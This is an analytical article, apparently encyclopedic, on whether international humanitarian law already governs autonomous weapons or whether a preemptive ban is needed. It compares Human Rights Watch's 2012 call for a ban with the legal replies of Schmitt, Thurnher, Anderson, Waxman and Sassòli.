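# Marco Sassòli, Schmitt, Thurnher, Anderson and Waxman on a Preemptive Ban on Autonomous Weapons

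## The proposed ban and the scholars who answered it

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. In November 2012 the advocacy organization Human Rights Watch called on governments to adopt a preemptive ban, a treaty that prohibits a weapon before any army fields it. In publications from December 2012 to 2014, five legal scholars preferred to start from existing law, namely international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how the parties to a war may fight. US military lawyers call it the law of armed conflict. The five scholars were Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher of the US Naval War College; Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who wrote for the Hoover Institution, a research institute at Stanford University; and Marco Sassòli of the University of Geneva.

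### What counts as an autonomous weapon system

Most of these authors used the US Department of Defense's definition of an autonomous weapon, which comes from Directive 3000.09, its November 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive defines it as a weapon that, after someone switches it on, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". To engage a target is to attack it. The definition includes systems that a human supervises and can override, as long as the machine can carry out the attack unaided. The department reissued the directive in January 2023, and the passage on supervised systems, which Heller (2023) quotes, has changed little apart from replacing "human" with "operator".

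Some weapons already fitted this definition in 2012. Anderson and Waxman, in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), named three: Patriot, a US land-based missile-defense system; Phalanx, a gun that protects US warships; and Iron Dome, which Israel uses against rockets. The choice these machines make is narrow. A crew programs Phalanx with parameters such as speed and altitude, and the gun fires at inbound missiles that match them. Human operators switch the systems on and can override them, and the targets are other machines, usually in places with few civilians. Sari (2026) still describes this kind of defensive use as the main use of autonomous weapons so far, but notes that machine learning is beginning to widen the range of targets and surroundings.

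The definition's limits are unclear. In *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014) conceded that even a landmine might qualify if "select" means only "triggered". They confined their argument to systems designed to choose among targets.

Human Rights Watch sorted weapons differently, by the human's place in the decision "loop". With a human in the loop, a person picks the target, as a pilot does before releasing a "fire and forget" missile that then steers itself. With a human on the loop, the machine picks targets while a person watches and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, the machine attacks without any human involvement. The organization feared this last kind most. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, meant the same kind when he wrote that none had "even left the drawing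 board", since his paper also describes the existing Patriot and Iron Dome systems.

Sassòli began with a description published in 2011 by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that promotes IHL and protects victims of war. In that description, an autonomous weapon can learn, or adapt its functioning to changing circumstances. No weapon could do that yet, he wrote, though people agreed that one might within twenty years. He found it unhelpful to talk about whether humans are in or out of the loop, because humans will always at least build and program the machine. Because their definitions differed, Anderson and Waxman could write that some autonomous weapons existed, and Schmitt and Sassòli that none did, without contradicting one another. A treaty that used the Defense Department's wording would therefore ban Patriot batteries, while one aimed at learning machines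 would not.

### The rules that apply to any weapon

Most of the rules in dispute appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States is not a party, but Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) explain in *Out of the Loop* that most of the treaty's core rules on attacks reflect customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

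Under the rule of distinction, attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. A rifleman may shoot an enemy soldier but not a farmer in the next field. If the farmer joins the fight, he loses his protection for as long as he takes part. This makes the rule hard to apply in wars where fighters wear no uniform.

A lawful attack on a military target may still kill civilians. The rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Human Rights Watch gave the example of an aircraft that locates an enemy leader in a city, where a school bus might then drive into the scene. The attacker would have to weigh the value of killing the leader against the lives on the bus, and an attack that was lawful a minute earlier may no longer be lawful.

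Attackers must also take feasible precautions to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, and they must call off an attack once it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. To help choose a munition, for instance, US targeting officers sometimes use software that estimates the civilian harm it would cause in a particular place. The legality of a commander's decision depends on the information available at the time, not on hindsight. Anderson and colleagues, who include former American and Israeli officials, add that both countries' forces take strict precautions, but that neither government has publicly settled whether it regards the duty as customary law.

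A weapons review comes much earlier, while a state is still developing or buying the weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges the state to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. A reviewer would reject a shell filled with glass shards that x-rays cannot detect in the wound, because it adds to a soldier's suffering and serves no military purpose. Lawyers call such a shell unlawful per se because its nature makes every use illegal. A rifle passes review even though a soldier may later murder someone with it.

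Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, noted in a 2013 report that states conduct these reviews themselves and need not disclose the results. He also observed that the United States had set up formal reviews as early as 1947. Bobillier, a master's student at Geneva, excerpted Heyns's report in a teaching case she prepared under Sassòli's supervision.

### Human Rights Watch's call for a treaty

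On 19 November 2012, Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report written with the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School. Its main finding was that fully autonomous weapons would fail the legal tests just described.

On distinction, *Losing Humanity* stressed that a soldier often has to read intentions. It gave the example of a frightened mother who runs after her two children and yells at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. A human soldier would understand the scene and hold fire, while a machine might register only a person running toward it and two armed individuals. On proportionality, the report held that no programmer could reproduce the human judgment the rule requires, and it quoted Schmitt, who later criticized it, on how hard the rule is to apply. It added that a robot sentry might shoot a fallen intruder again because it could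 not tell whether he was badly wounded or faking.

They also invoked the Martens Clause, a long-standing provision of IHL that measures the means of warfare against the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". Bobillier reprinted these passages too, and asked students whether targeting involves subjective human judgment or only the objective application of parameters. Nobody had a fully autonomous weapon to test in 2012, so the evidence consisted of invented scenarios and the opinions of specialists such as the roboticist Noel Sharkey. The authors called their work an initial evaluation.

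Other objections would hold even if a machine could follow the rules. A machine without compassion would not spare people whom the law let it shoot, as soldiers sometimes do. An autocrat could turn such machines on his own population without fearing a mutiny. Leaders who risked no troops might go to war more readily. Human Rights Watch granted that robots free of fear and rage had some humanitarian benefits, but thought that defenders of the technology ignored the drawbacks. Human Rights Watch (2012) also warned in its press release that the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for the harm would weaken the law's power to deter future violations.

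It proposed a treaty to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, and called for reviews of technologies that could lead to them.

The Defense Department issued its directive two days after the report. The directive set out a process rather than a prohibition. Designers, testers and lawyers would check autonomous functions from the start of development, and systems had to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Writing on the international law blog Opinio Juris, in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), Anderson called the two approaches strongly incompatible.

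Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations* describes what followed in 2013. In April a coalition of civil society groups coordinated by Human Rights Watch launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In May Heyns presented his report to the UN Human Rights Council and asked states to adopt national moratoria. In November the 117 states parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to hold a meeting of experts on the subject.

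The CCW consists of a general treaty and separate protocols on particular kinds of weapon. There were five protocols at the time, and a sixth could have covered autonomous weapons. But the CCW's members decide by consensus, so a single objecting state can block a decision, as the Carnegie Council points out. The experts met for four days in May 2014.

### The texts and their authors

Anderson and Waxman circulated a draft in April 2012, before Human Rights Watch published. Their essay, *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (Anderson and Waxman 2012), came out in *Policy Review* that December. Anderson taught at American University's law school in Washington and Waxman at Columbia Law School. Both belonged to the Hoover Institution's task force on national security and law, and Waxman had earlier held posts at the State Department, the Defense Department and the National Security Council. They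 wrote for lay readers, mostly about how the United States should design and review autonomous weapons. Because there was no campaign yet to answer, they spent little space on treaties banning the weapons, which they called "unworkable as well as ethically questionable".

Schmitt published the first of these direct replies to Human Rights Watch in February 2013. He chaired the international law department at the Naval War College but was not writing on behalf of the Defense Department. He argued that some conceivable autonomous weapons would already be illegal and that the lawfulness of the rest would depend on how armies used them, so he considered a general ban a mistake. He referred readers to several earlier pieces on the wider legal debate, including Anderson and Waxman's essay.

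In April 2013 the Hoover Institution published a longer, revised version of Anderson and Waxman's 2012 essay, at about 12,000 words. This time they responded directly to the case for a ban. They argued that states should regulate autonomous weapons through weapons reviews and codes of conduct that develop along with the technology.

"Out of the Loop" followed in the *Harvard National Security Journal* in May. Schmitt wrote it with Thurnher, a lieutenant colonel in the US Army who taught in his department, and they drew part of it from the February reply. They concluded that a ban was premature and that its proponents underestimated how far existing law would control the weapons.

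The two pairs endorsed each other's work. Anderson wrote on Opinio Juris that Schmitt and Thurnher "have it right as a legal matter" and had supplied the basic legal position underlying the Defense Department's approach. Anderson and Waxman responded to Heyns's report on the national security site Lawfare, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, and credited Schmitt and Thurnher with having shown "in doctrinal detail" that the law of armed conflict already contained robust requirements. Their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of publications suggests, because the later texts rework the earlier ones and Anderson and Waxman relied on Schmitt and Thurnher for much of the close legal analysis.

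Sassòli came from outside this American circle. He was a professor of international law at Geneva, where he directed the department of public international law and international organization, and he had earlier worked for the ICRC. He also held a post at the Université du Québec in Montreal and was a commissioner of the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organization. But his article appeared in volume 90 of *International Law Studies*, a journal of the Naval War College, Schmitt's institution.

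In *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, Sassòli (2014) argued that autonomous weapons might improve respect for IHL if they could one day perceive the information the law makes relevant, apply the law to it and reliably do only what their makers intended. States would also have to agree on how to interpret several rules for machines. Near the start, Sassòli wrote that his first feeling about the weapons was "not skepticism, but hope". A note to that sentence cites Anderson and Waxman's Hoover paper for an assessment and a call for regulation. It also mentions the roboticist Ronald Arkin, whose plea for such machines Sassòli found powerful but "not always entirely convincing".

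The same volume carried the article by Anderson, Waxman and Daniel Reisner, a lawyer in private practice who had headed the international law department of the Israel Defense Forces. They expanded the Hoover paper into a proposal to adapt existing law on three levels: an international instrument that stops short of a ban, national rules, and guidance for manufacturers and armed forces. They cite "Out of the Loop" throughout. They say their view of what makes a weapon indiscriminate by nature generally follows Schmitt and Thurnher, as well as William Boothby, who wrote a standard work on weapons law.

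## The case against banning the weapons in advance

Human Rights Watch argued that states should ban fully autonomous weapons because they could not comply with IHL. Schmitt and Thurnher replied that poor judgment alone does not make a machine an illegal weapon. Like Anderson, Waxman and Sassòli, they also argued that some machines might spare civilians whom soldiers would kill. Anderson and Waxman's main objection was practical. They argued that automation arrives too gradually for a treaty to draw a workable line between banned and permitted weapons.

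### Unlawful weapons and unlawful attacks

Schmitt and Thurnher accused Human Rights Watch of confusing the rules on which weapons are lawful with the rules on how an attacker may use a lawful weapon. The first set outlaws biological weapons, for example, even against enemy troops. An attack has to satisfy both sets, but a weapon is unlawful per se only if it breaks the first.

Autonomy matters little to most of those rules. The ban on needless suffering concerns the wound, however the attacker chose the target. If an autonomous aircraft carried bombs whose fragments surgeons could not find, the bombs would make it illegal. Uncontrollable effects likewise make a weapon illegal whether or not it is autonomous, as with a contagion or malware that is likely to spread from military networks into civilian ones.

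The rule against weapons that nobody can aim at a specific military target is the difficult one, because Human Rights Watch's main complaint was that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher answered with the example of the Scud missiles that Iraq fired in the Gulf War of 1990–91. Iraq broke the law when it launched them at cities because, although the cities contained military objectives, the missiles were too inaccurate to hit any of them reliably. But Iraq could have fired the same missiles at troops in open desert, and some did strike very large military installations without seriously endangering civilians. The Scud was therefore a lawful weapon that Iraq used unlawfully. On this reading, a weapon is indiscriminate by nature only if an attacker could not use it discriminately in any of the circumstances it is intended for.

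They then applied the test to a machine that cannot recognize civilians. An army could lawfully send it against a tank formation in a remote desert, or a navy could use it far from shipping routes, because there would be no civilians for it to mistake for the enemy. Using it on a road that carries both army trucks and family cars would be illegal, though the weapon itself would not be. The machine's range, endurance or programming must keep it within areas without civilians, they added, and arguably its operating time needs a limit too, since few places stay free of civilians for long.

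Their third example, by contrast, is an anti-personnel system designed for cities, where fighters and civilians mix. If its sensors and software cannot distinguish the two, the system is unlawful per se, even before it is used. With this example they concede a good deal to Human Rights Watch, whose most vivid scenarios involved such machines among civilians. If those machines are as bad at distinguishing fighters from civilians as the organization expected, existing law already forbids them.

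So the distinction refutes the claim that autonomy by itself makes a weapon illegal. It does not show that a treaty would be a mistake, because states may ban a weapon that has some lawful uses, as many did with antipersonnel mines in 1997. It is also uncertain whether armies would use a desert weapon only in the desert. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2014), a report on a meeting of experts in Geneva that March, records that some participants thought such systems could comply with IHL when they performed simple tasks in predictable places, while others doubted that anyone could ensure that armies used them only there. A weapons review would not settle the matter, since Schmitt and Thurnher themselves say that reviewers examine a weapon's intended use and not its possible misuse. They doubted that reviews would hold back autonomous weapons as a class.

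Human Rights Watch wanted reviewers to test weapons against the Martens Clause, but Schmitt and Thurnher read the clause as a safety net for cases that no treaty covers. Because so many treaties are now in force, they thought it exceptionally unlikely that a weapon could comply with all other law and violate only the clause. Peter Asaro of the New School, an American university, told the ICRC meeting that the clause also points to public conscience as a source of new law. If he is right, the clause can support a treaty even where it would not give reviewers grounds to reject a weapon.

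### Whether a ban would cost civilian lives

The argument from civilian protection starts with the duty to take precautions. An attacker must choose the available weapon likely to harm civilians least, as long as the choice sacrifices no military advantage. Schmitt and Thurnher concluded that a commander may not use an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would do less harm, with the same chance of success and no significant risk to its operator. They considered this rule the key to the controversy because it would keep autonomous weapons that fail this test out of an attack without a new treaty.

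An autonomous weapon might sometimes endanger fewer civilians than a human-controlled one, for example because it has better sensors or carries a non-lethal weapon that no crewed system has. Under a ban, the commander could still lawfully attack with the cruder human-controlled weapon, provided the expected harm was not excessive, and more civilians would be at risk. This reasoning is valid if the autonomous weapon would do less harm in some attacks and the army would carry out those attacks without it.

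They had good evidence that humans make mistakes. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. In 1994 American F-15 pilots made a close visual pass over two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi aircraft and shot them down. These cases show that having a human in the loop does not guarantee that targets are identified correctly. They are weaker evidence that autonomous weapons would do better, since a computer that reads altitude correctly might still fail to recognize an airliner.

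Anderson and colleagues drew on the Libyan war of 2011. NATO's crewed aircraft were reportedly too slow, and could not stay overhead long enough, to hit fast-moving vehicles accurately in towns full of civilians. The alliance asked the United States for surveillance drones and then for armed ones. The authors reasoned that the less time passes between identifying a target and firing, the less chance civilians have to come near it. But people piloted those drones remotely, so the case fits an objection in the ICRC report that armies could get many of the supposed benefits of autonomy from remotely operated weapons. The American authors replied with mainly military reasons, that an enemy can jam or hack the link to the operator and that humans may be too slow for future combat.

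Sassòli based his argument less on sensors than on the failings of soldiers. He wrote that a robot "cannot hate, cannot fear", and does not get tired or hungry. People often kill to avoid being killed, whereas a robot has no survival instinct and can wait until it has established that the target is legitimate. Schmitt and Thurnher likewise imagined a machine that holds its fire until someone shoots at it. Sassòli added that only human beings can deliberately break the rules they are given. He expected it to be easier to make an engineer in a peaceful workplace follow the rules than a soldier on a battlefield.

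This depends on a technical assumption. In his summary for the ICRC meeting, Sassòli stated that even machines that learn must not do what their makers do not want, and that people must always be able to predict their behavior. A robotics specialist told the same meeting that robots become less predictable as they gain decision-making power. If so, Sassòli's condition is harder to meet in the machines that might have the judgment he hoped for. Obedience is also a risk, because a perfectly obedient machine will carry out a criminal program.

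Asaro argued more generally that anyone who justifies autonomous weapons by the lives they might save must show that this outcome is likely, not merely possible. Only a handful of countries conducted formal weapons reviews, so he doubted that most of the weapons that spread around the world would be carefully vetted. This seems the strongest reply to the civilian-protection argument. Schmitt and Thurnher showed that a ban could lead to more deaths in particular attacks, but whether it would increase deaths overall depends on what all the other users would do with the technology, which they did not estimate.

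Sassòli held that one may weigh a machine's strengths against its weaknesses and ask whether it complies with IHL as well as an average soldier would, but that someone must make this comparison for every attack. A good record in past attacks would not be enough. The machine would have to identify the attacks it could not handle well enough and leave them to a human, and states would first have to set the parameters for the comparison.

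Schmitt and Thurnher asked instead what a reasonable attacker would do. If a reasonable person with all the machine's information would hold fire because of doubt about a target, the machine must hold fire too. The same standard determines how much risk an army must accept to spare civilians. They insisted that the law must not hold machines to a higher standard than weapons that humans operate. Heyns agreed at the ICRC meeting that nobody could require perfection, but predicted that in practice people would hold machines to significantly higher standards, as they do medical specialists.

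These standards can lead to different conclusions about the same weapon. If average soldiers at a certain kind of checkpoint wrongly shot a civilian in five of every thousand encounters, and a machine did so in three, the machine would do better than the average soldier. But if one of its three victims was a blurred shape at which no reasonable person would have fired, that shot would fail Schmitt and Thurnher's test. And if a remotely controlled gun that made only one such error per thousand encounters were available and would do the job equally well, the duty of precautions would rule out the machine. Sassòli also accepted that duty, so for him matching the average soldier was necessary but not always sufficient.

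### Automation in small steps

Anderson and Waxman expected autonomous weapons to arrive "one small automated step at a time". Their 2013 paper for Hoover describes a small armed robot that scouts ahead of infantry in a town. At first it only looks for the signatures of enemy weapons and alerts a soldier, who decides whether to shoot. A later version attacks unless the soldier vetoes it. The next one selects and fires by itself, but asks permission if it expects civilian harm above a set level. A treaty would have to forbid one of these steps, even though no single step looks like the invention of a new kind of weapon.

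An inspector may not even be able to tell from the machine's design which step it has reached. Anderson and Waxman (2017), in *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*, argued that autonomy depends on both the machine and its operator. A person who nominally supervises a dozen fast weapons may have no real chance to stop any of them. Human Rights Watch had also seen this problem, and counted a weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to matter. An inspector would therefore have to study training, workload and orders as well as hardware.

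Anderson and Waxman also thought the process was inevitable. In the Second World War, anti-aircraft guns already had crude mechanisms for predicting a bomber's path, and civilian industry now develops much of the necessary technology for products such as self-driving cars and surgical robots. Armies want speed and weapons that keep working when the enemy jams communications. Schmitt and Thurnher added that a single remotely piloted aircraft can require scores of personnel.

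A blurred boundary is a real difficulty for a treaty, but Anderson and Waxman overstated it. Laws often draw lines across a continuum, and the Pentagon drew several in its 2012 directive. Under that policy, as Schmitt and Thurnher describe it, human-supervised weapons could defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden attacks but could not select people as targets. Lethal systems that went further needed approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. If such categories can govern American procurement, a treaty could use similar ones. Verifying that other countries respect them is much harder, and on that point the objection is still largely sound.

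Anderson and Waxman warned that someone, perhaps in China or Russia, might build and sell a weapon for use in cities that fires at anything that is shooting and cannot take account of civilians. Such a weapon would be far easier to make than a lawful one. They concluded that the United States would need international norms as well as defenses against it, and that those defenses might be more autonomous themselves. A supporter of a ban could use the same example to argue for negotiating quickly.

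Instead of a ban, Anderson and Waxman proposed evolving codes of conduct, with the United States taking a leading part. It would insist that every country review these weapons under existing law, with special scrutiny of systems that choose their own targets. It would also explain its own standards and invite other countries to compare theirs, so that shared practices could gradually emerge. To do this, it would have to resist its habit of secrecy about military technology where feasible. Anderson and Waxman wanted the United States to act before international opinion settled on either an unrealistic ban or no constraints at all.

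In 2014 Anderson and colleagues, now with Reisner, turned this into a three-tier process covering the weapons' development, deployment and use. They granted that such weapons pose special risks, but held that states could adapt the existing law of armed conflict to deal with them. This approach would let governments revise the rules as they learned how the machines behaved, but it relies on states to examine themselves and share what they find, and, as Heyns had pointed out, they need not publish their weapons reviews.

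Both American pairs wrote with their own country's security in mind. Schmitt and Thurnher began from the "substantial interest" of the United States and its allies in keeping a technological edge, and noted that the law of war has never required a fair fight. Anderson and Waxman described American interests as legal, moral and strategic, and wanted the United States to shape the rules it would later have to follow. Sassòli hoped the weapons would lead to better respect for IHL, a hope he connected with the violations he had seen people commit in war. The Americans also made humanitarian arguments, alongside a strategic case that Sassòli did not make.

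### How far Sassòli's objection went

Sassòli opposed the claim that autonomous weapons could never comply with IHL, which is a narrower position than rejecting a ban outright. In his summary for the ICRC, he wrote that most arguments of principle against the weapons either misunderstand the law or fail when the weapons are compared with other ways of fighting. Neither that summary nor the abstract of his article addresses whether states should conclude a treaty.

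Sassòli was open to the weapons in principle but very cautious in practice. Until there was revolutionary technical progress, he advised limiting them to high-intensity conflicts against declared hostile forces, in situations that require no proportionality assessment. Even then, they would have to sense when someone was surrendering or was already out of the fight. He guessed that their use in counterinsurgency was still some time away. A tank battle in the desert would probably qualify, provided the machine could recognize a crew that gave up. Schmitt and Thurnher would also have restricted a crude machine to such places, but by applying the ordinary rules to each attack rather than by setting a general interim limit.

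Sassòli's summary is consistent with a temporary ban on uses outside the limits he describes there, but not with Human Rights Watch's original argument for a permanent ban on all autonomous weapons. His position therefore only partly supports that of Schmitt and Thurnher, who called a complete ban "insupportable" as a matter of law, policy and operational good sense.

### The premises in 2026

Schmitt and Thurnher thought a ban would come too soon or not at all, because no fully autonomous weapon existed yet and states would not give up a weapon before they understood its value. They knew of only one modern precedent for banning a weapon before it was used, the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers. States gave up little under that protocol, they noted, because lasers that dazzle temporarily can generally serve the same purpose.

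The claim that no such weapon existed has become harder to defend, though how much harder depends on the definition. In 2014 the ICRC reported that weapons with significant autonomy in selecting and attacking targets were already in use, mostly for defense against objects in simple surroundings. Amoroso, in *The Legality of Autonomous Weapons Systems Under International Humanitarian Law*, finds that operational applications already exist. Swissinfo's *We have a unique opportunity to regulate autonomous weapons* (2024), an interview with an ICRC legal adviser, states in its introduction that killer robots are on the battlefield.

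The war in Ukraine shows why people still disagree about this. Russia has used Lancet drones, which circle a set area and then attack a preselected target without further human help. Ukraine has used Punisher drones, which have some autonomous targeting ability, against stationary sites such as fuel and ammunition stores. People normally supervise both, and it is unclear whether either has ever operated fully autonomously. By the Pentagon's definition, a drone is semi-autonomous if it attacks only the particular target a person chose, but the same drone would be autonomous if it chose among the vehicles it found. This is an example of the small-step problem, and it supports Anderson and Waxman's description of the technology better than Schmitt and Thurnher's description of weapons still being designed.

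States that already own autonomous weapons would have to give them up under a general prohibition, which makes one harder to obtain than it was in 2013. But governments can no longer argue that the weapons are too hypothetical to regulate.

Schmitt and Thurnher have so far been right about the chances of a treaty. In 2024, the ICRC's legal adviser called for a binding agreement by 2026. Larson (2026) reported in *World must rein in autonomous weapons* that on 25 August 2026 the United Nations and the Red Cross were still urgently appealing for international regulation. They warned that the world was "dangerously close" to a future in which such weapons could target humans. By then, states had discussed the weapons under the CCW for more than twelve years without agreeing on the rules.

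But the proposals have changed since 2012. In *Autonomous weapon systems raise ethical concerns for society* (2021), Maurer, the ICRC's president, told the CCW's review conference that states should prohibit unpredictable and anti-personnel systems and strictly regulate the rest. Several of the old objections are weaker against such a treaty. It could allow missile defenses, as well as the attack on tanks in the desert if the weapon was predictable and did not target people. But it would forbid the urban anti-personnel system even if engineers made it reliable, so Schmitt and Thurnher's worry about giving up a weapon that might better spare civilians still applies there.

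The case for prohibition now also rests more openly on ethics. The main objection of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that Human Rights Watch coordinated at its launch, is that letting machines use lethal force is incompatible with human dignity. The legal argument that autonomous weapons cannot respect IHL remains common, but Anderson and Waxman replied in 2017 that it assumes too much about what technology will be unable to do far into the future. Neither their reply nor the distinction between unlawful weapons and unlawful uses answers the dignity objection, which would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. A defender of autonomous weapons has to argue either that the lives they save outweigh the affront to dignity, or that being killed by a machine is no worse than being killed by a distant gunner who never sees the target.

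## Whether targeting law requires subjective judgment

Many critics of autonomous weapons argue that targeting law requires value judgments, that machines cannot make them, and that autonomous weapons therefore cannot obey the law. Schmitt and Thurnher accepted that the law requires such judgments and that machines would be unlikely to make them in the foreseeable future. They rejected the conclusion because humans can make the judgments before the weapon attacks. Sassòli denied that the law requires value judgments at all. Anderson and Waxman mostly did not address that legal question, and replied that nobody can know what machines will never be able to do.

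### Judgments made in advance

Schmitt and Thurnher wrote that subjectivity "permeates" the rules on attacks. An attacker has to decide how valuable a target is, how many civilian deaths would be excessive, which precautions are feasible and how much doubt about a target is too much. Markus Wagner, one of the scholars they answered, had concluded that the rules on distinction and proportionality would restrict autonomous weapons so severely that the weapons would be useless.

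They replied that human judgment still enters the process, but earlier than in an ordinary attack. People decide in advance how much civilian harm or doubt the weapon may accept, and turn these limits into numbers that software can compare with its sensor readings. For example, the software might lower its estimate of the probability that a person is a fighter if the person is small enough to be a child, and raise it if the person is carrying a weapon. If the estimate fell below a threshold that a human had chosen, the weapon would hold fire and either break off the attack or ask a human. It would not have to judge whether the threshold was right. Schmitt and Thurnher compared such limits to rules of engagement, the orders that tell soldiers when they may fire, which are often stricter than the law.

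The decisive judgment comes when a commander sends the weapon into a particular battle. Commanders must understand the values in the software and the weapon's range and blast radius, and consider whether those values suit the place. The legal test is whether the decision to launch was reasonable. That decision generally becomes less reasonable the longer the weapon operates after the last human adjustment, because the commander's information goes out of date. For instance, an army may have set the limits after studying the daily routines of people near the target, and routines change. If the weapon travels underwater or the enemy jams its radio link, the launch will probably be the last chance to exercise human judgment.

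### Sassòli's objective assessment

In his 2014 summary for the ICRC, Sassòli wrote that targeting law depends on "an objective assessment of facts". Several authors and military manuals call the assessment subjective, and he asked whether they were describing an unfortunate reality or stating what the law demands. He thought the assessment should ideally be as objective as possible.

Sassòli's argument is most convincing for distinction. Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, quotes a passage from Sassòli's article saying that nobody has to make a value judgment about a person before lawfully killing them in war. The test is whether the person is a combatant or is visibly taking part in the fighting. Sassòli applied this to Human Rights Watch's example of the children with toy guns. He wrote that the soldier could not fire if the pistols were obviously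 toys, even if the mother were inciting the children to hatred and they really wanted to kill the soldier. The soldier therefore only has to recognize the toys, whatever the children intend. Heller agrees, but adds a harder version in which the guns look real and the mother shouts nothing that settles the matter. He concedes that a human would be better at seeing that the children in that version are playing.

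Proportionality is harder to treat as a question of fact. Sassòli wanted an agreed formula for both human soldiers and machines, with indicators of what an attacker should and should not take into account. He accepted that every attack would need its own assessment, and that manufacturers might be unable to cope with the infinite variety of situations. But he saw no reason why a case-by-case assessment had to be subjective. He was right to distinguish the two, just as the correct dose of a medicine depends on the patient but not on the doctor's personal values.

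However, a formula for proportionality would have to state how many civilian deaths a given military gain can justify. States would have to choose that number, because no observation can establish it. The governments that negotiate Sassòli's formula would therefore make the value judgment, much as programmers and commanders do in Schmitt and Thurnher's account. In both cases, the machine applies values that people have already set, so opposite premises lead to the same conclusion, that a machine's inability to make value judgments does not make it unlawful.

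They still disagree about whether two commanders may lawfully reach different answers. Schmitt and Thurnher relied on the ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I, which allows commanders a fairly broad margin of judgment as long as they use common sense and act in good faith. On that view, one army could accept one civilian death per tank and another could accept two, and both might be acting reasonably. An agreed formula would require both armies to use the same scale.

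### Civilian harm and military advantage

Anderson and Waxman called the comparison between civilian harm and military advantage "apples and oranges". They noted that people can recognize grossly excessive harm, but there is no accepted formula for other cases. Some military lawyers judge a planned attack by comparing it with earlier ones.

A program would estimate the harm, estimate the advantage and check the balance against some standard of "excessive". Its designers would have to assign values to targets and categories of people, perhaps by training the software on examples of human decisions. They would also have to set the level of confidence required before the machine fires. In 2013, Anderson and Waxman thought engineers were a long way from building a program that could do this in places full of civilians, but they treated it as an engineering problem that might one day be solved.

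Civilian harm is easier to calculate than military gain. US targeting officers already estimate the number of casualties from a weapon's precision and blast, the tactics, the likelihood that people are inside nearby buildings and what those buildings are made of. Schmitt and Thurnher had no doubt that a machine could do the same calculation. But the number does not show whether the attack is lawful. US forces use it to determine how senior an officer must approve the attack, and that officer still has to weigh the harm against the expected gain. Civilian harm is also judged without hindsight. If an attacker reasonably expects five civilian deaths and fifteen people die, the attack was proportionate as long as five deaths would not have been excessive.

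Military advantage is harder to assess because it changes with the course of the war. In Schmitt and Thurnher's example, an attack on a command post that would kill five civilians brings more advantage early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat. Similarly, destroying a tank that is firing on friendly troops brings more advantage than destroying one far from the front. Sassòli also thought that military advantage was the greatest difficulty for a machine, because it depends on the commander's plans and on what both armies are doing, which a machine cannot learn by looking at the target.

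### An illustration with one tank

Schmitt and Thurnher suggested that one civilian per tank would generally be a reasonable limit in high-intensity conflict. Suppose an army launches an autonomous aircraft to hunt tanks for twelve hours, with a limit of one expected civilian death per tank. At launch, an enemy armored division is advancing. Five hours later the enemy government falls and its troops start to go home. In the eighth hour the aircraft finds a tank parked beside a farmhouse, estimates 0.8 civilian deaths, and attacks because that is below the limit. Even if the estimate of civilian harm is accurate, the limit is now wrong because the tank's military value has fallen to almost nothing.

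Schmitt and Thurnher would require a limit that is either very conservative or adjustable. Headquarters could radio the aircraft to lower an adjustable limit to zero. They also imagined software that adjusts the limit itself, for example by accepting less civilian harm when a tank is driving away from the front. That might save people near a retreating tank, but the software could not detect from a parked tank that the tank's government has fallen.

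If the limit is fixed, they would have the commander not launch the weapon whenever a tank no longer justifies any civilian deaths. This works only if the commander knows at launch that the war is about to turn. A limit of one civilian death was conservative when the aircraft took off, but no longer was three hours after the collapse. A commander who had reason to expect the collapse should not have sent the aircraft out for twelve hours. One who had no such reason may have acted lawfully, even though no reasonable person who had heard the news would order the attack on the farmhouse tank.

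Sassòli would require the army to update the machine constantly about military operations and plans. Without these updates, he wrote, even a perfectly programmed machine could not "be left alone in applying the proportionality principle". He made an exception for attacks in which the attacker can expect no effects on civilians, or clearly negligible ones. If the aircraft lost contact, it would have to spare the farmhouse tank, but proportionality would not prevent it from attacking a tank in an empty field.

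Sassòli writes in the abstract of his article that the machine also needs updates to determine what counts as a military objective. After the collapse, destroying a tank may offer no definite military advantage, and the tank would then no longer be a lawful target, even in the empty field.

Sassòli called this the most serious IHL argument against weapons that remain fully autonomous for considerable periods. It is a large concession, and it follows from his own premise that military advantage is a matter of fact, since a machine would need current facts to assess it.

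The two positions are close in practice. While the radio link works, Schmitt and Thurnher would favor adjusting the limit, and Sassòli would insist on updating the machine. Where there are no civilians, all three could accept a weapon that operates out of contact. Launching one on a long mission near civilians would usually be unreasonable under Schmitt and Thurnher's test, and Sassòli's requirement would rule it out. They differ on short missions out of contact, such as twenty minutes over a village while the front is stable. Schmitt and Thurnher could accept such a mission, but Sassòli's demand for constant updating, read literally, excludes it, although he was mainly worried about longer periods. This difference matters most where the enemy is jamming communications.

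### Settings that avoid the calculation

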